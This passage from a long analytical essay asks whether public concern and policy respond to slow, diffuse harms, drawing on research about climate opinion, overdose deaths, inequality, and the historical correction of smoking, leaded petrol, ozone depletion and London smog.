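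Acting on the shock may not have reduced harm overall, either. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that coal and other fossil-fuel power stations replaced much of the lost electricity, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. If they are right, the phase-out protected Germans from a sudden, frightening harm but exposed them to more of a slow, diffuse one.

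### Extreme weather and concern about the climate

Weather suits these designs because people do not choose which weeks are hot. In *Turning Personal Experience into Political Attitudes*, Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin (2012) matched Americans' survey answers with the local temperature in the week before each interview. For every 3 degrees Fahrenheit above normal, people were about 1 percentage point more likely to say that there was solid evidence of global warming. A week 10 degrees hotter than normal would change the answers of about three people in a hundred, and the effect soon wore off. The survey question measured belief in warming, not support for government action.

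In *Extreme weather events and climate change concern* (2016), David Konisky and colleagues combined several years of a large American survey with official records of heat, drought, floods and hurricanes. People who had recently been through more extreme weather were slightly more concerned about climate change, but extreme weather over longer periods made no difference. If a flood from a few years ago no longer affects concern, a series of floods cannot build it up unless they come close together.

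Effects can be stronger close to the damage. Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger (2020) studied Californian votes on costly environmental measures and found that support rose by 5 to 6 percentage points in neighbourhoods within 5 kilometres of a recent wildfire. The effect had almost disappeared by 15 kilometres. It was concentrated in Democratic areas and close to zero in Republican ones, so fire seems to have raised support mainly among people whose party had already told them what caused it.

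*Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna et al., 2025) combined a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries with estimates of how many people extreme weather had affected in each country. Exposure to most kinds of extreme weather did not predict support for climate policies, but believing that climate change had affected the weather did. Because the survey was taken only once, it cannot show whether the belief or the support came first. People who already support climate policy may be more likely to blame climate change for a storm.

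The optimistic reply depends on more than people noticing damage. Nearly everyone notices a flood, but its effect on demand for cutting emissions depends on whether people link the flood to emissions. That link has to come from scientists, journalists or politicians.

### Which kind of action voters reward

Even when a disaster does create demand for action, governments can meet it by helping the victims rather than preparing for the next disaster. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American election returns with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 spent on preparedness prevents about $15 in future damage.

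The $15 estimate may be high. The National Institute of Building Sciences, an American non-profit, calculated in 2005 that federal grants for reducing disaster damage saved about $4 for each dollar spent, and later raised the estimate to $6. Even if the saving was only $4, voters were failing to reward a very good investment.

They may have had understandable reasons. People know who sent them a relief cheque, but they may never learn that a levee kept their house dry. *Learning about Voter Rationality* argues more generally that a disaster can change how sensible people vote because it gives them a chance to learn how good their leaders are. Voters can judge a relief effort within days, but a preparedness programme may go untested for decades.

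Gasper and Reeves (2011) found evidence of this closer attention in county results from elections for president and governor between 1970 and 2006. Voters punished presidents and governors for severe weather damage, which they could not have prevented, but responded much more strongly to what those officials did about it. When a president turned down a governor's request for federal aid, the president lost votes and the governor gained them.

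This makes voters look less foolish, but politicians still have the same incentive to wait for the damage and then respond well. The reward does not last long. When the Elbe flooded eastern Germany in August 2002, the government's energetic response won the Social Democrats about 7 points in the affected areas at the election a month later. About a quarter of that gain remained at the 2005 election, and none in 2009.

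Officials may never have a dramatic rescue to perform when a harm is slow. Preventing it is much more like building a levee, where the costs come now and the benefit is harm that people avoid years later.

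## How to test whether slow, diffuse harms raise concern

Most of the events researchers have studied did their damage within hours or days, often on television. With a slow harm, researchers can't compare concern before and after a single moment, so they have to measure the harm for many years and check whether concern changes with it. They also need to know which feature of the harm they are testing, because "slow" can refer to any of three.

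### Slow onset, diffuse victims, unclear cause

- Slow onset makes a harm hard to notice, because no year looks very different from the one before. This blocks the first link in the chain from harm to correction.
- Diffuse victims may notice the harm without worrying much about it, because each of them suffers only a little, and no group has a strong reason to make everybody else worry. This blocks the second link, from visible harm to concern.
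- Unclear cause means that people do not know what produces the harm, or disagree about it. They may be very worried and still not know what to ask the government for, or ask for opposite things. This mainly blocks the third link, from concern to demand for correction.

A harm can have one of these features without the others.

| Harm | Slow onset | Diffuse victims | Unclear cause |
|---|---|---|---|
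| The sea eats away the cliff under a small village | Yes | No | No |
| Hackers steal the records of about 147 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax in 2017 | No | Yes | No |
| Pneumonia kills people who attended a veterans' convention in Philadelphia in 1976 | No | No | Yes, for about six months |
| American overdose deaths rise from the 1990s | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Income inequality rises | Yes | Yes | Yes |

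The villagers will probably demand a sea wall however slowly the cliff retreats, because each can see whose house is next. Slow onset is a much bigger obstacle to public concern when the other two features are also present.

Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, call some slow threats "creeping crises". These build up over time and across places, cause smaller incidents beforehand, and get patchy attention and an inadequate response. Because the incidents look unrelated, people may deal with each one and miss what connects them. For example, hospitals treat resistant infections while doctors elsewhere keep overprescribing antibiotics. Dealing with a symptom can even make the crisis worse if everyone then stops paying attention.

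Their Dutch example shows how such a threat can reach the agenda. Experts had warned about organised crime in the Netherlands for years, but politicians did not make it a priority. In September 2019, a gunman killed Derk Wiersum, a lawyer for a key witness against a gang leader, outside his home in Amsterdam. The next day, politicians called for a broad campaign against organised crime.

Boin and colleagues see one advantage in a creeping crisis, that it gives the authorities time to act. But we cannot use their concept to estimate how often slow threats go uncorrected, because the definition includes an inadequate response and so excludes slow threats that governments dealt with early.

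### How quickly people get used to a harm

In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there. When they retired, their successors started from the smaller stocks that remained. Pauly mentioned a colleague's grandfather who, in the 1920s, was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that kept getting caught in his mackerel nets off Denmark. A scientist who had never heard such stories would not think of tuna as missing from those waters.

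Pauly's baseline shifts as one generation replaces another. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, found that the way people judge the weather shifts much faster. They searched 2.18 billion tweets, posted by 12.8 million users in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, for a list of weather words. They then related the number of weather tweets in each county and week to the temperature, and to how far the county's temperatures over the previous fifteen years had departed from their 1981–1990 average.

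The test works because late March has warmed a lot since the 1980s in some counties and hardly at all in others. If people judge the weather against a fixed memory of the 1980s, the same warm week should draw the same amount of comment in both kinds of county. If they judge it against recent years, people who have had several warm Marches should say less about the next one.

People's idea of normal weather seemed to come from the weather of two to eight years earlier, with the most weight on two to four years. During cold parts of the year, a week 3°C below the 1981–1990 average drew extra comment at first, but after about five years of such weeks it no longer did. Unusual heat in humid places seemed to become unremarkable faster, although that estimate is less precise.

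Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped commenting on the weather because they had learned to cope with it. They scored the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these tweets more negative, and still did so after five to ten years, long after people had stopped remarking on the weather.

Moore and colleagues applied this moving baseline to 40 climate simulations of the 21st century with very high emissions. Temperatures rose far above the 1981–2010 average, but only slightly above what people would by then consider normal. In about a quarter of years, the weather would have seemed cooler than usual.

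This study is the best evidence on how fast a baseline can move, but it measures remarks about the weather, not concern about climate change. The tweets cover less than three years, so the estimate comes from comparing places and seasons rather than following people as they got used to the heat. The study also covers only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues think people may not get used to floods or wildfires as easily.

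Records might help people notice slow change, since they are measured against the whole past and not just the last few years. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* relates 1,605 people's survey answers to the number of record-hot days where they lived in 2022. Ten extra record days raised people's rating of that year's heat, compared with earlier years, by about 0.08 points on a five-point scale. The extra days had no detectable effect on belief in climate change.

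### A model of concern with a moving baseline

A simple model shows how much the speed of this adjustment could matter. The numbers are invented. Suppose that concern is the gap between the harm and what people have come to think of as normal:

concern = harm − baseline

Each year, the baseline closes a quarter of that gap. Three-quarters of this year's concern therefore carries over to the next year, and any new harm adds to it:

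next year's concern = ¾ × this year's concern + growth in the harm

A test can compare a slow harm that grows by 2 units a year with a sudden harm of 20 units that stays.

| Year | Slow harm | Concern about it | Sudden harm | Concern about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 20 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.6 | 20 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.5 | 20 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 7.5 | 20 | 1.5 |
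| 50 | 100 | 8.0 | 20 | 0.0 |

Concern about the slow harm never goes above 8, because at that level the quarter of their concern that people lose each year equals the 2 units that new harm adds. If the government acts only when concern reaches 10, it will act on the sudden harm but never on the slow one, even when the slow harm is five times as large. But the sudden harm keeps concern above 10 for only three years, which may be too short for a correction that takes a decade.

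The ceiling is the harm's yearly growth divided by the share of the gap that closes each year, here 2 ÷ ¼ = 8. So the result depends on both numbers:

| Change to the model | Highest concern about the slow harm | When concern reaches 10 | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Never | – |
| The baseline does not move | No limit | Year 5 | 10 |
| The baseline closes a tenth of the gap each year | 20 | Year 7 | 14 |
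| The harm grows by 3 units a year | 12 | Year 7 | 21 |
| Growth starts at 2 units and rises by half a unit every year | No limit | Year 5 | 15 |

The last row supports the optimistic reply, because people will notice a harm that keeps speeding up even if they get used to things quickly. Concern also rises past the ceiling when a harm grows by a fixed percentage. If the harm grows 10 percent a year, concern settles at about 29 percent of the harm, so it reaches 10 when the harm reaches about 35. By then, the harm may be much harder to reverse.

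A small event can also matter more than its size suggests. If concern about the slow harm is close to 8, one year of the harm growing by 4 units instead of 2 is enough to raise concern to 10. Something like this may have happened with the 1969 fire on the Cuyahoga River.

The model assumes that people get used to harm, so it is not evidence that they do. The evidence for how fast they do comes mostly from Moore and colleagues. When a baseline closes a quarter of the gap each year, the experience behind it is four years old on average, within their range of two to eight years. The effects of other harms may fade more slowly. In Newman and Hartman's 2010 survey, the effect of a nearby mass shooting seemed to last more than ten years.

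### Overdose deaths and worry about drugs

Drug overdoses in the United States are a slow harm with unusually good data, because officials count the deaths and pollsters have asked about drugs for decades. *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2003–2023* (Garnett and Miniño, 2024) reports that the death rate rose from 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2003 to 32.6 in 2022. By 2024 it had fallen to 23.1, according to CDC's *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* (2026). The next table compares some of these rates with the yearly March polls in Gallup's *Drugs*.

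| Year | Overdose deaths per 100,000 | Worried a great deal about drug use |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 8.9 | 42% |
| 2007 | 11.9 | 45% |
| 2017 | 21.7 | 44% |
| 2020 | 28.3 | 42% |
| 2022 | 32.6 | 38% |
| 2023 | 31.3 | 46% |
| 2024 | 23.1 | 45% |

Between 2003 and 2022, the death rate almost quadrupled, but worry did not rise with it. The share of people who worried a great deal fell by 4 points, which could easily be chance.

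Over shorter periods, concern sometimes did rise with deaths. The share who worried a great deal rose from 34 percent in 2014 to 47 percent in 2019, as heroin and then illicit fentanyl killed more people. AP-NORC's *Americans Recognize the Growing Problem of Opioid Addiction* reports that 43 percent called the use of prescription painkillers a serious problem in their community in 2018, up from 33 percent in 2016.

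The rise did not last, even though the deaths continued. According to the Pew Research Center, about 70,000 Americans died of overdoses in 2017 and nearly 92,000 in 2020. Yet the share of Americans who called addiction a major problem in their community fell from 42 percent in 2018 to 35 percent in 2021. Even in areas where death rates had risen most, it fell from 44 to 38 percent. In early 2022, drug addiction ranked last among 18 priorities for the president and Congress.

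A moving baseline can explain part of this record. It fits the rise and fall of worry and also the latest polls, in which only 37 percent worried a great deal in March 2026, although the overdose death rate in 2024 was still more than twice that of 2003. But it doesn't fit the pandemic years, when overdose deaths jumped and worry should have risen with them. Pew suggests that deaths from COVID-19 may have overshadowed overdoses. If so, a new problem can reduce worry about an old one, not only its salience. Hilgartner and Bosk's account of competing problems would not predict this.

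Public concern about drugs peaked before most of the overdose deaths occurred. Gallup reports that 63 percent of Americans named drugs as the country's most important problem in September 1989, shortly after President George H. W. Bush gave a televised address on the subject. The share had been 27 percent that May, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. Between 2007 and 2016 it averaged 1 percent. Crack cocaine had brought violence to many cities by 1989, so overdose deaths measure only part of the harm people were reacting to. Even so, speeches and news coverage clearly had a large effect on the timing.

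News coverage of the early opioid epidemic also tracked deaths poorly. *Breaking the News or Fueling the Epidemic?* compares American news articles with deaths involving one common group of prescription opioids from 1999 to 2005. Monthly deaths more than doubled, from 0.81 to 1.90 per million people, but coverage peaked when celebrities used drugs, Congress held hearings or drug companies did something newsworthy.

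The victims were also spread so thinly that few residents of a small town could have noticed the increase without statistics. At the national rates, a town of 10,000 people would have lost about one person a year to overdoses in 2003 and about three in 2022. Gallup's *Majority Now Say U.S. Losing Ground on Illegal Drug Problem* reports that 74 percent of Americans called the national drug problem very or extremely serious in 2023, but only 35 percent said so of their own area. The local figure had stayed between 29 and 35 percent since 2000.

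People did not agree on the cause or the remedy, either. In a 2001 poll collected by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, 52 percent thought that stopping imports of illegal drugs would be among the most effective ways to control drug use, while 36 percent chose treatment programmes. These were reasonable answers to a question about all drugs, but stopping smugglers would have done little about the painkillers that American doctors were prescribing.

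When drug deaths fell, people judged the improvement largely by who was president. The death rate dropped by 26 percent between 2023 and 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. In late 2025, 74 percent of Republicans told Gallup that the country had made progress against illegal drugs, up 62 points from 2023, while the share of Democrats who said so fell by 7 points. Brown University School of Public Health's *Progress, problems and partisanship* (2026) reports that this partisan effect has grown since the mid-2010s.

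### Inequality and support for redistribution

Rising income inequality has all three features, and economists had reason to expect it to correct itself. In a well-known model by Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard, voters choose the rate of a flat tax, and the government divides the revenue equally among everyone. If the middle voter earns $50,000 and the average income is $60,000, a 10 percent tax costs this voter $5,000 and pays back $6,000. If the rich get richer and the average rises to $80,000, the same tax still costs the middle voter $5,000 but pays back $8,000. The middle voter should want more redistribution as inequality grows.

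Kelly and Enns (2010), in *Inequality and the Dynamics of Public Opinion*, found the opposite in American data from 1952 to 2006. They measured opinion with "policy mood", which combines hundreds of survey questions into one yearly figure for how liberal the public is. Their regression was of a type called an error correction model. Without its control variables, it looks roughly like this:

change in mood = a + b × (last year's mood) + c × (change in inequality) + d × (last year's inequality)

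The *c* term is the immediate reaction to a change in inequality. The *b* and *d* terms allow a slower reaction. Because *b* is negative, mood drifts over several years towards a level that depends on inequality. In the long run, one more unit of inequality changes mood by −*d* ÷ *b*. If *b* were −0.5 and *d* were −1 (invented figures), mood would eventually become 2 points more conservative.

Kelly and Enns found that when inequality rose, public mood became more conservative and support for welfare fell. In *Low incomes make poor more conservative, study finds* (Lowery 2010), Enns says that the opinions of people with high and low incomes moved in parallel, although the poor still wanted more redistribution than the rich. Low-income people were more aware of inequality than most, so ignorance did not seem to explain the shift. Enns suggested that people may respond to how the media discuss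 inequality and government rather than to inequality itself.

In the fifty-five years of data, American inequality changed direction only once, falling until about the 1960s and then rising. Anything else that made Americans more conservative after the 1960s could produce the same result. Taylor Grant and Matthew Lebo argued in 2016 that error correction models often find links between series that merely drift over time, and they used Kelly and Enns's study as one of their examples. Enns, Kelly and colleagues defended the method.

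Johnston and Newman (2016), in *Economic Inequality and U.S. Public Policy Mood Across Space and Time*, found that the result did not hold after important corrections to the model. They also compared people in more and less equal places and found slightly *more* support for redistribution where inequality was higher. Comparing places avoids the problem of series that drift over time, but people's politics may affect where they choose to live.

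Kelly has since weakened his claim. In the Niskanen Center's *Why Rising Inequality Doesn't Stimulate Political Action* (2021), he says there is little strong evidence that the public as a whole responds consistently in either direction, except that poor people seem to become less supportive of redistribution. One of his explanations is that people get used to the level of inequality they live with. It is therefore doubtful that inequality makes the whole public more conservative, but neither side has found anything like the strong demand for correction that Meltzer and Richard's model predicts.

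Policy mood may also miss some of the demand for government action. McCall and Kenworthy (2009) found that Americans objected to inequality and wanted the government to act, but not through traditional redistribution. McCall later argued in *The Undeserving Rich* that concern peaks when the rich prosper while opportunities shrink for everyone else, and that people then want better jobs, pay and schools. A researcher who asks only about welfare would miss much of this demand.

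IPSP's review *Value in equality* (2025) reports that people underestimate inequality, but that giving them the true figures has only limited effects on how much redistribution they want. This suggests that low demand for redistribution is not simply due to ignorance of the figures, and that publishing better statistics may do little to stop baselines from shifting. However, showing people a figure once in an experiment is a weak test of how they would respond to hearing it every month for years.

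Personal comparisons seem to raise concern about inequality more than statistics do. The political scientists Meghan Condon and Amber Wichowsky asked people to imagine talking to someone rich or someone poor. Condon told the Niskanen Center that those who compared themselves with the rich wanted more spending on food assistance, education and unemployment insurance, but some also felt less able to influence politics. Outside the experiment, such comparisons have become rarer because the rich increasingly live apart from everyone else, so inequality can grow while becoming harder to see.

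The effect of seeing inequality also depends on who would benefit from correcting it. Newman and Reny found in *The Color of Disparity* that local inequality was consistently associated with more support for liberal economic policies only where the poorer residents were not Black.

Western Europe offers a more hopeful case, in which the public may have responded late to a slow harm. In eleven of twelve countries, public opinion shifted sharply towards progressive taxation between 2008 and 2019, after inequality had risen in most of them for about fifteen years. But the 2008 financial crisis came at the start of the shift, so that sudden shock may have caused it rather than the slow rise in inequality.

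## How slow harms have been corrected

Societies have nevertheless greatly reduced some slow harms. In the mid-1960s, 42 percent of American adults smoked. By 2025 the figure was 9 percent, according to preliminary government data cited in *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook* (Stobbe 2026). Countries have also stopped selling leaded petrol for cars, phased out most of the gases that damaged the ozone layer and cleared coal smoke from cities such as London. These four cases are the best evidence for the optimistic reply, although in some the public played only a small part.

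### Smoking

Lung cancer among British men over 45 rose sixfold between 1930 and 1945. In 1950, researchers in London and the United States published studies linking the disease to cigarettes. The British government took until 1957 to endorse the London team's conclusion without reservation (Berridge, 2007, *Medicine and the Public*).

The public heard much sooner that cigarettes might cause lung cancer. *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) reports that 90 percent of Americans had heard or read this in June 1954, but only 39 percent believed it. Belief reached 50 percent in 1957 and stayed near that level for five years. Behaviour changed even less. According to *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians*, American cigarette consumption fell by 6 percent in 1954 and then rose again. Gallup found no steady fall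 in the smoking rate until after 1972. Newspapers covered the harm widely, but smokers couldn't see in themselves a cancer that might appear thirty years later.

Doctors and officials created their own event because no disaster had forced action on smoking. George Godber, the deputy chief medical officer in Britain's health ministry, was frustrated that the ministry was doing so little. He and a chest physician, Charles Fletcher, decided to approach the Royal College of Physicians, which had turned down a similar request in 1956 because its president doubted that it should advise the public. This time the college agreed. It hired a public relations consultant and launched its report in March 1962 at its first press conference. The US Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesman on public health, published a similar report in January 1964.

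Marshall (2014), in *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion*, cites a survey sponsored by the tobacco industry in which 65 percent already wanted a warning on cigarette packets the day before the Surgeon General's report came out. Support rose to 72 percent within days but was back at 64 percent six weeks later. Marist Poll describes American perceptions as shifting almost overnight after the report, but the poll it cites, from January 1965, found 62 percent support for warning labels. The belief that smoking caused lung cancer showed a more lasting change, rising from 53 percent of Americans in July 1963 to 62 percent in March 1964 and 81 percent in 1977.

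British ministers saw no such demand. Kenneth Robinson, a Labour health minister in the 1960s, later said that the lack of public support had been his main constraint, and that the answer was to change opinion through health education. Britain banned cigarette advertisements on television in 1965 and put warnings on packets in 1971. Cigarette sales peaked in 1973, according to *Bringing you the best*. By Berridge's account, leading politicians did not begin to think anti-smoking measures could win votes until the 1970s, so some British policy came before public demand for it.

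Marshall compared 59 federal tobacco proposals in the United States with national polls. The public backed 70 percent of the proposals, and 47 percent of all 59 became policy. Proposals with public support succeeded 56 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for those without it. This is fair evidence that public demand helps to produce policy, although Marshall used a loose standard for whether policy matched opinion. For example, he counted a tax rise of 15 cents a packet as agreeing with a poll about a rise of 43 cents.

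The outcome also depended on which branch of government decided. Federal agencies supported new restrictions in 86 percent of the cases they took up, courts in 63 percent and Congress in 50 percent. Congress, the elected branch, was the least willing to act on a popular cause, though campaigners chose which branch to approach, and that may explain part of the gap.

### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol had an early focusing event, but it drew attention to large doses in factories rather than to the slow harm from small doses in everybody's air. In October 1924, a year after the fuel went on sale, five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that was making the additive. The makers suspended sales in 1925. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General then found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926 with better protection for workers.

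In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. But the first big change came because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers needed to meet new limits on exhaust fumes. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore required large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel from 1974. An environmental group also sued the EPA, and in 1973 a court gave the agency 30 days to decide whether to limit lead in petrol on health grounds. The agency chose to reduce it in stages.

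A national health survey found that average blood lead fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in petrol lead. In 1982, the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead in petrol, but this evidence helped change its mind. In 1985, the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90 percent. Average blood lead fell from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in 1976–1980 to 2.8 in 1988–1991, although part of that fall came because manufacturers stopped using lead solder in food cans.

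Public pressure mattered more in Britain, where the Campaign for Lead-Free Air began in 1982. Soon afterwards, *The Times* published a leaked letter in which the government's chief medical officer warned that lead in petrol was probably lowering children's intelligence. The government agreed in April 1983 to move to unleaded petrol. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

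### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any loss, but newspapers reported the warning that autumn, many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and the US government banned most of them in 1978. People reacted strongly to a harm they could not see, and it probably helped that they could switch to substitutes such as roll-on deodorant.

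Other uses of CFCs kept growing. In March 1985, governments signed a convention that committed them to cooperate but set no limits. Two months later, Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. On NASA's satellite maps, the loss looked like a hole. In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to end that use entirely.

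The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that the ozone hole had not driven the talks, because scientists had not yet proved what caused it. His account deserves weight, but it is hard to believe that the maps had no influence on the politicians who had to approve the treaty. In their 2022 assessment for the United Nations, scientists expected Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

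### Urban smoke

London's smoke was the easiest of the four harms to see and took the longest to correct. The Registrar General's published weekly counts showed hundreds of extra deaths in the city during the fogs of 1873 and 1880. Londoners were used to fog and liked open fires, and the laws that restricted smoke from furnaces exempted household fires.

From 5 to 9 December 1952, still, cold air trapped smoke over London. Newspapers reported early that prize cattle were choking at the Smithfield show. The human toll became clear only when officials counted the deaths, about 4,000 by the first estimates and perhaps 12,000 by a later one. In January 1953 Harold Macmillan, the housing minister, told Parliament he was not convinced that new general legislation was needed. He later proposed a committee to his colleagues, partly so that the government would appear busy.

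The committee recommended controls on household smoke in 1954. A Conservative backbencher, Gerald Nabarro, then introduced his own bill, which pushed the government into promising legislation. The Clean Air Act of 1956 let councils ban smoke from homes and helped households pay for new grates. Coventry and Manchester had already set up smokeless zones, so a policy was available when a national law became politically possible.

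A similar fog in December 1962 killed several hundred people, not thousands. The Act may not explain all of the difference, since households were already switching to gas and electricity. The geographers Andris Auliciems and Ian Burton argued in 1973 that smoke had been declining before the Act and that the Act had less effect than people assumed.

### How long correction took

| Harm | First good evidence | Effective policy | Delay |
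|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, United States | 1950 | Several measures; steady decline after 1972 | About 22 years |
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1965 | 1985 limit on lead | 20 years |
| Ozone layer | 1974 | 1987 treaty | 13 years |
| Household smoke, London | 1880 | 1956 Act | 76 years |

The length of these delays depends on the starting date. London's delay was less than four years, counted from the smog of 1952, and the United States' was 60 years, counted from 1925, when doctors warned against leaded petrol. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* dates suspicion of smoking to the early twentieth century and scientific acceptance to 1954.

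Many people were harmed while they waited for slow harms to be corrected. The Surgeon General's 2014 report estimated that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since 1964, by which time the government had already accepted the evidence that smoking was harmful.

### What took the place of a disaster

London had a disaster on its doorstep. The other three harms depended more on substitutes for one.

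| Substitute | Smoking | Leaded petrol | Ozone layer | Urban smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted indicator | Surveys and cancer deaths | Blood lead | Ozone readings | Weekly deaths |
| Identifiable victims | Non-smokers, later on | Children | None in particular | Mostly old or ill people |
| Revealing documents | From lawsuits in the 1990s | Leaked letter in Britain | Not important | Not important |
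| Vivid image | Not decisive | None | Map of the hole | The smog itself |
| Cheap replacement | None for most smokers | Other ways to raise octane | Yes, for spray cans | Gas and smokeless fuel, with grants |
| Officials ahead of demand | Yes, in Britain | Yes, in the United States | Yes, by the 1980s | No |

All four harms had an indicator, and there is good evidence that politicians notice indicators even without a disaster. In *The policy agenda effects of problem indicators*, Kristensen, Mortensen and colleagues (2022) compared 17 indicators, including crime, unemployment and carbon emissions, with more than 220,000 parliamentary questions in seven countries between 1960 and 2015. They put each indicator on a scale from 0, the best level in any of the countries, to 1, the worst, and used an error correction model like the one Kelly and Enns used for inequality.

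If an indicator worsened by the whole scale, the issue's share of questions rose by about 1 percentage point in the same year. The long-run effect of a bad level is about 1.7 points (0.967 ÷ 0.579), which is large given that the average issue gets 1.88 percent of the questions. But real changes are much smaller than the whole scale, and one extra point of unemployment raised unemployment's share of questions by only 0.04 points.

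The effect of a problem's level is encouraging for slow harms, because a bad but stable figure would lose politicians' attention if they judged it only against recent years, as people seem to judge the weather. Members of parliament also asked more questions when their country did worse than others, and did not immediately ask fewer after a year of improvement. But more questions do not necessarily lead to new laws, and Kristensen and colleagues could study only problems that already had an official statistic.

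As the contrast between COVID-19 and avian influenza suggested, how fast an indicator builds up also affects what governments do about it. Drawing on American policy on Ebola and influenza, DeLeo (2017) argues in *Information Matters…Sometimes* that when cases pile up quickly, advocates have no time to build support for new laws. Politicians often ignore a slow build-up, but if they notice it, substantial reform is more likely because advocates have had time to work out a policy and gather votes.

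This fits blood lead, where measurements accumulated slowly and reached officials who already had a rule they could tighten. It also fits the ozone layer, since diplomats had been discussing CFCs for years before the hole appeared. DeLeo's own evidence for the hopeful pattern is thin. It rests mainly on the laws Congress passed after the avian influenza outbreaks, and Hurricane Katrina, which struck in the same period, also made Congress think about emergencies. DeLeo adds that people rarely dispute counts of disease, while interest groups fight over measures of the economy and the climate.

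Governments can also stop publishing an indicator. The Trump administration closed the federal Office on Smoking and Health, and *Tobacco Product Use among U.S. Adults* (Agaku, 2026) reports that routine publication of the adult smoking rate was interrupted. Agaku calculated the 2024 rate, 9.9 percent, from the government's survey. *U.S. smoking rate hits an all-time low* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health) describes academics as filling the gap. They could do so only because the government was still collecting the data. In May 2026, the government released a preliminary figure for 2025.

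The argument about smoking changed because second-hand smoke had identifiable victims, non-smokers who had not chosen the risk. Gallup found that the share of Americans who considered second-hand smoke very harmful to adults rose from 36 percent in 1994 to 55 percent in 1997. But Marist Poll cites a 1976 survey in which 51 percent already supported a ban on smoking in public places, five years before the first major studies linking second-hand smoke to lung cancer. Many people just disliked the smoke. People may demand correction of a harm more readily when it annoys them every day than when it shortens their lives.

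The tobacco lawsuits of the 1990s exposed what cigarette companies had known about their product. In a 1963 memo, a lawyer for Brown & Williamson had described the company's business as selling "nicotine, an addictive drug". After Congress failed to pass a law, 46 states settled with the companies in 1998. The settlement restricted advertising and required payments of about $206 billion over 25 years. The documents may have sped up the decline in smoking but did not start it, since the smoking rate had already fallen to 26.5 percent by 1992, according to UW-CTRI's *Federal cigarette smoking rate dips below 10%* (2026).

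Cheap replacements probably did more to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals and leaded petrol than any image or document. People could keep their refrigerators and cars, which avoided the stage in Downs's cycle when the public learns what it would have to give up and loses interest. Smokers had no such replacement, and smoking took much longer to decline.

Officials who act early can also create support for what they have done. Marshall cites research by Julianna Pacheco finding that public support for smoking restrictions in American states tends to rise after smoking bans, whereas the thermostatic model would predict less demand for restrictions. People may have discovered that they liked smoke-free restaurants, or the bans may have made smoking seem less normal.

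### Why four successes are weak evidence

Like Schubert's examples of averted disasters, these cases are hand-picked successes, so they cannot show how often societies correct slow harms. They also cannot show which substitutes work, because uncorrected harms may have had the same ones.

Suppose that a researcher finds 50 slow harms, of which governments corrected 10 (these figures are invented).

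| | Corrected | Not corrected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted indicator | 9 | 27 | 25% |
| No trusted indicator | 1 | 13 | 7% |

Three-quarters of the harms with an indicator went uncorrected. Someone who studied only the corrected harms might still conclude that indicators nearly always lead to correction, because nine out of ten of those harms had one.

Some slow harms have grown worse despite decades of excellent statistics. The national health survey that recorded the fall in blood lead also recorded a rise in adult obesity, from 15 percent in the late 1970s to about 40 percent in the early 2020s. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958, and its concentration has risen from about 315 parts per million to more than 420. Neither harm had a cheap replacement for its causes when the alarm began.

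A fairer test would work like this:

1. Choose the harms from a list that somebody made before the outcomes were known. In 1965, for example, President Johnson's science advisers published a report on pollution that covered pesticides, sewage, solid waste and carbon dioxide. The review of preventable cancers is another possible starting point, because it covers failures to reduce exposure as well as successes. A collection of scandals would be biased in the opposite direction.
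2. Look for harms that the list missed. Experts in 1965 could not name problems that nobody had measured, and these are the ones most likely to go uncorrected for a long time.
3. Define correction in advance, for instance as halving people's exposure within 30 years of the first good evidence.
4. Treat unfinished cases as unfinished. In 1960, ten years after the first good evidence, smoking would have looked like a complete failure.
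5. Record why the harm fell. If households abandon coal because gas is more convenient, the air improves without any demand for correction.
6. Record whether the harm weakened the people and institutions that had to correct it.

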